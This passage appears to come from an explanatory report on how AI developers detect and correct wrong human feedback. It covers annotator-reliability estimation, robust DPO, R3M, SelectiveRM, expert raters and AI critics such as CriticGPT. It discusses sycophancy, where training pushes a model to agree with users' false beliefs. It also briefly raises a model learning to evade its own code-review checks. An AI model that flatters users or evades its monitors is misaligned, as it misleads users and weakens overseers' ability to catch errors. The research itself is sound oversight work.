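Hu and colleagues emphasise the rise at 10 percent, but the rate was lower at 20 percent, so the small rise could be due to chance. The increases at 50 and 100 percent are more convincing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that training on conversations preferred by biased users reduced honesty, and that lowering the share of bad data only partly helped. The biased users in each of Hu and colleagues' scenarios had the same slant, so their experiment tests errors that teachers share rather than errors that vary from teacher to teacher.

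## Finding and correcting wrong feedback

Developers can deal with wrong feedback while people are still judging, when combining annotators' answers, when training on them, or when setting the reward. Every method needs some sign that a label is wrong, and most rely on disagreement with other annotators, with labels on similar answers, or with a model's own predictions. This works for scattered errors, but an error that most annotators share causes little disagreement, and the few who avoid it appear to be wrong.

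### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people answer the same questions, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the method as widely used in crowdsourcing.

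The method starts from a guess about each annotator's accuracy, uses it to work out the likely answers, and then uses those answers to revise the accuracies. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives the steps for statements that annotators label true or false. For annotator k, let a_k be the probability of labelling a true statement "true", and b_k the probability of labelling a false statement "false". The first step calculates q, the probability that a statement is true:

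q = T / (T + F)

T is the probability of the recorded labels if the statement is true. It is the product, over all annotators, of a_k for those who answered "true" and 1 − a_k for those who answered "false". F is the same probability if the statement is false, so it multiplies 1 − b_k for each "true" and b_k for each "false". The second step updates the annotators' accuracies:

a_k = (sum of q over statements that k labelled "true") / (sum of q over all statements)

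b_k = (sum of 1 − q over statements that k labelled "false") / (sum of 1 − q over all statements)

The program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. This version treats true and false statements as equally common at first, while the full method also estimates how common each is.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer 100 two-option questions, and each person's accuracy is constant across questions. The table shows how often they disagree in two situations, and the accuracies the method estimates.

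| | Scattered errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 questions | 60 questions |
| Only Ana disagrees | 5 | 30 |
| Only Ben disagrees | 10 | 5 |
| Only Carla disagrees | 25 | 5 |
| Ana's estimated accuracy | 98% | 67% |
| Ben's estimated accuracy | 86% | 95% |
| Carla's estimated accuracy | 71% | 95% |

When errors are scattered, a first pass that treats the majority's answer as correct estimates Ana's accuracy at 95 percent, Ben's at 90 percent and Carla's at 75 percent, or odds of 19, 9 and 3 to 1. If only Ana disagrees, the odds in favour of the other two are 9 × 3 / 19, or about 1.4 to 1, so the majority is still slightly more likely to be right. After many passes, Ana's estimated accuracy reaches 98 percent. Her answer then has a 79 percent probability of being right even when both colleagues disagree with her, though a simple majority vote would have rejected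 it.

In the second situation, Ana is a geographer who answers every question correctly. Ben and Carla wrongly choose the best-known city on the same 30 questions, as people do when they name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and each also makes five mistakes of their own. Their true accuracy is 65 percent, but the method rates them at 95 percent and Ana at 67 percent. It also gives the popular wrong answers a more than 99 percent probability of being correct.

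The cause is the assumption that annotators err independently among questions with the same right answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* identifies as central to the method. Under that assumption, the only good explanation for Ben and Carla agreeing so often is that both are usually right. More computation can't solve the problem, because three independent annotators with accuracies of 67, 95 and 95 percent would produce the same pattern of agreement on average, so the counts can't distinguish that case from this one.

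They also fit a third explanation, in which every answer is reversed and all three annotators are usually wrong. Programs assume this isn't the case. The version in *SkillAggregation* draws each starting accuracy at random between 50 and 100 percent.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes modelling what annotators know instead of inferring their reliability only from agreement. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula according to how well an annotator's choice should reflect their real preference. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. This could protect Ana's answers, but only if the developer has good information about who knows geography.

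### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Most comparisons in a preference dataset come from a single annotator, which leaves nobody to compare that person with. A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can still correct for the errors on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Let ℓ(A over B) be the ordinary DPO loss for a label that says answer A is better than answer B. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, robust DPO uses:

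corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(A over B) − ε · ℓ(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the part of the loss that flipped labels contribute. Suppose A is better, and the label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. When we average the corrected loss over both cases, the ℓ(B over A) terms cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(A over B) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

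For example, if ε = 0.2 and a model gives A a 75 percent chance of being preferred, the ordinary loss is 0.29 for a correct label and 1.39 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.08 and 1.75. Their average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.29, the loss a clean label would have given.

The correction needs more data because it increases the effect of individual labels in both directions. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

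The researchers tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40 percent of the comparisons. It reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO with the flipped labels reached 0.88. The test suited the method, since the researchers had removed close comparisons and flipped labels at random among the rest. They also trained Llama 2 on human-labelled conversations, where nobody knows the true rate of flipped labels, and assumed a rate of 10 percent (ε = 0.1). With robust DPO, Llama 2's win rate improved by 51.2 percent over the starting model, compared with 45.8 percent with ordinary DPO.

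Outside such experiments, errors depend on the question. Suppose annotators are wrong 15 percent of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 65 percent of the time on the rest, where a misconception is common. The average is 20 percent, so the developer sets ε to 0.2. With a recorded share p′ for the false answer, the corrected loss has the same effect as training on a share of:

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

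On the misconceptions, this raises the false answer's share from 65 to 75 percent, because the method treats the minority's correct labels as flips and removes some of them. If 60 percent of comparisons favour Sydney, the same correction raises that share to 67 percent. A model trained at β = 10 from a starting rate of 20 percent would then answer Sydney 99.6 percent of the time instead of 94 percent. On the easier questions, the false answer's corrected share falls below zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the reward gap without limit.

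Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same annotators, they contain the same misconceptions. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, a correction designed for noisy rewards failed to repair wrong answer keys, even when it was given the true noise rate.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proposes a method that doesn't need the flip rate ε. It uses loss functions for which ℓ(A over B) and ℓ(B over A) always add up to the same constant. Random flips then shrink the differences in average loss between good and bad reward models but don't change their ranking. The paper gives annotators who always favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's as an example of one-sided error. Its guarantee doesn't cover them, because it requires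 error rates below one half and they are wrong every time GPT-3's answer is better.

### Reducing the influence of suspect labels

Other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own error term, δ, in a method called R3M:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ)

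Here A is the answer that the annotator chose. A positive δ lets the formula account for the choice without giving A a higher reward. Training adds a penalty of λ · |δ|, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, so δ stays at zero unless the label is surprising enough. For each comparison, the best value is:

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(A) − r(B)))

At λ = 0.5, δ becomes positive when the reward model scores the answer the annotator rejected above the one they chose. The label still affects training, but its pull on the reward model can't exceed λ. If the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 5 percent, the label's pull would ordinarily be 0.95, but R3M limits it to 0.5.

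Bukharin and colleagues proved that R3M can recover the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A steady error rate of 10 percent doesn't meet this condition, because doubling the data also doubles the errors.

The R3M experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on existing human comparisons, and Claude 3 judged the results against the starting model. Adding R3M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9 to 64.1 percent on conversations and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent on summaries. A simpler approach was to train one model, drop the comparisons with small reward gaps and train again. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries but worse than ordinary DPO on conversations, so discarding labels can also do harm.

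R3M gave a positive δ to 1.2 percent of the conversation comparisons, which came from HH-RLHF, while Cleanlab flagged 39 percent of that dataset. R3M's figure depends directly on λ, so it isn't a reliable count of errors either. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels R3M flagged than with the others, which suggests that many of them were questionable, though a language model and a reward model can make the same mistakes.

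R3M offers some protection against errors that skew in the same direction if they affect only a minority of labels. In one robot simulation, artificial annotators gave too much weight to the end of each clip. Robots trained with R3M reached 79 percent of the performance that the true reward would have produced, compared with 69 percent for the standard method, although results varied considerably between runs.

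SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for labels that contradict those on similar answers. A language model first converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program then matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, and each match has a cost:

cost = (distance between the two texts)² + (difference between the recorded label and the predicted score)

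A match scores well when the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. The program keeps only the best-scoring set of matches that covers a fraction κ of the data, and trains the reward model on that set. A sensible κ is about one minus the noise rate, so a developer who expects 20 percent of labels to be wrong would keep 80 percent of the data.

To test SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three training sets and left the test sets unchanged. The method reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best earlier methods achieved most of that reduction, reaching 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. When they used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its safety scores also rose, from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

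Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM could fail if wrong labels form a systematic pattern that resembles correct ones. They mean deliberate attacks, but an ordinary misconception also forms such a pattern. Like Cleanlab, SelectiveRM would then tend to flag the correct labels as wrong, and it would discard them. It could also discard the sincere preferences of a minority, such as those of the low-income students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant.

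### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

A developer who knows the direction of a shared error can change the reward without identifying any wrong labels. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy. When a user states a false belief, the corrected reward is:

r_corrected = r − λ · A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. The researchers derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

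λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the running example, the user believes that the capital is Sydney, 60 percent of comparisons favour Sydney, and β is 10. The ratio m₁/m₀ is about 58, so λ is about 0.41, equal to the lead in reward that annotators gave Sydney. With the penalty, the model answers Sydney 20 percent of the time, as it did before training. Without the penalty, it would do so 94 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that meet the no-increase condition, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. The penalty does not change any sycophancy the model had before this stage.

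Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They did not test the correction themselves, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

The developer needs a program that recognises agreement reliably, because strong optimisation favours the agreeing answers that the program misses. Suppose it misses one in ten, perhaps because they imply that Sydney is the capital without stating it. Those answers make up 2 percent of the starting model's output, and they keep their full weight of 58 because they avoid the penalty. After training at β = 10, the model agrees with the user 62.5 percent of the time, mostly in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues warn of this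 risk and note that users and models often express a stance only through framing.

The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. If annotators favour Sydney even when the user has expressed no view, there is no agreement with the user to penalise.

### Experts, abstentions and sources

Hiring specialists can reduce errors that come from ignorance, so that fewer labels need correcting afterwards, but specialists still miss things. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers asked contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python to review code. The contractors took about 50 minutes per example and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught substantially fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The researchers blamed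 short reviews most, followed by gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs.

Letting annotators answer "I don't know" can remove guesses that lean in one direction. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other 70 guess, with 56 choosing Sydney and 14 choosing Canberra. Sydney wins by 56 to 44. If half of the guessers for each city abstain instead, Canberra wins by 37 to 28. This works only if annotators realise they are guessing.

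People may also avoid the option not to answer. McAleese and colleagues let their contractors decline tasks, but the contractors declined only 4 percent, typically because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered raters the answer "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to try not to use it.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people use sources to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Individual ratings were correct 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote among about five raters was correct 80.6 percent of the time. An AI system that searched the web was correct 87.7 percent of the time. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the same verdict.

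Although the human raters were less accurate than the AI overall, they did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3 percent of those sentences, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When the raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, which implies about 85 percent accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

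When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As raters became more skilled, the evidence alone stopped helping, and help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing its tools on its own annotators.

### AI critics

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticizes other models' answers, to help annotators notice more mistakes. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and check that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should find. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much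 worse.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, but the AI reported more nonexistent bugs than humans did. Contractors who edited the AI's critiques found about as many problems as the AI alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The researchers then applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24 percent of those cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6 percent of cases.

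These figures cover only answers that the critic had flagged, so they don't show that 24 percent of all the flawless-rated data was wrong. The comparison with 6 percent also combines two effects. The critic may have picked out worse answers, and its critiques may have helped reviewers see faults or persuaded them of faults that weren't there. Still, the study found hundreds of errors that a first annotator had missed. It did not test whether correcting them would produce a better model.

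*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable code reviewer that OpenAI has since built, based partly on lessons from CriticGPT. Being able to read and run a project's entire code helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. This suggests that its advice is useful, though programmers can also accept bad advice or ignore good advice. The reviewer also exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that OpenAI had trusted.

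### Whether AI help adds shared errors of its own

McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. If most annotators copied the same critic's mistakes, the Dawid-Skene method would rate those annotators as the most reliable.

Evidence from people who received AI help supports the concern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's output raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly. The gain on questions it had answered wrongly was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

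Whether AI help is worthwhile depends on how accurate the group would be without it. If 101 annotators are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is almost always right. If they all defer to a critic that is right 90 percent of the time, each annotator becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90 percent. If the annotators share misconceptions, however, their majority may be right no more than 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example with misleading questions, and deferring to the critic would help. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the human majority was about 7 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so the case for some AI help on checkable facts is strong.

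How a developer provides the help also matters. Showing evidence without a verdict leaves the annotator to draw the conclusion. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves first. Recording that first decision would give the developer labels that the critic had not influenced.

The risk is greater when the critic and the model under review are the same. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer share one underlying model, so they could both miss the same bug. Code authors acted on 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on model-written code, compared with 53 percent for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but admit they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to evade its own checks. Neither figure includes bugs that both the reviewer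 and the author miss, because those bugs get no comment.

### Evidence from outside the group

Analyzing agreement among annotators cannot reveal an error they all make, because the labels look the same as they would if everyone were right. To find it, a developer needs information that doesn't come from the annotators' shared beliefs, such as an official source, the result of running a program, a specialist's independent answer or an error planted on purpose.

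A small amount of such evidence can correct a much larger set of labels. In the earlier example, looking up the 30 questions on which Ana disagreed with both colleagues would raise her estimated accuracy to about 100 percent and lower theirs to 65. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human labels to set the starting values for a Dawid-Skene estimate based on two AI classifiers. Keeping the verified answers fixed throughout would be safer than using them only as starting values, because later rounds can drift back toward whatever the classifiers agree on.

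The developer also has to check questions on which everyone agrees. If Ana had shared the misconception, there would have been no disagreement to investigate. A random sample finds common errors quickly but can miss rare ones. If 2 percent of labels are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong label.

Outside evidence can be wrong too, as many of the stored queries in BIRD were. The verified labels in the study by Jain and colleagues came from human raters, though carefully chosen ones. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. No source contains the right answer for judgments of tone or offensiveness, but a developer can compare the annotators' judgments with those of a broader sample of the people who will use the model.
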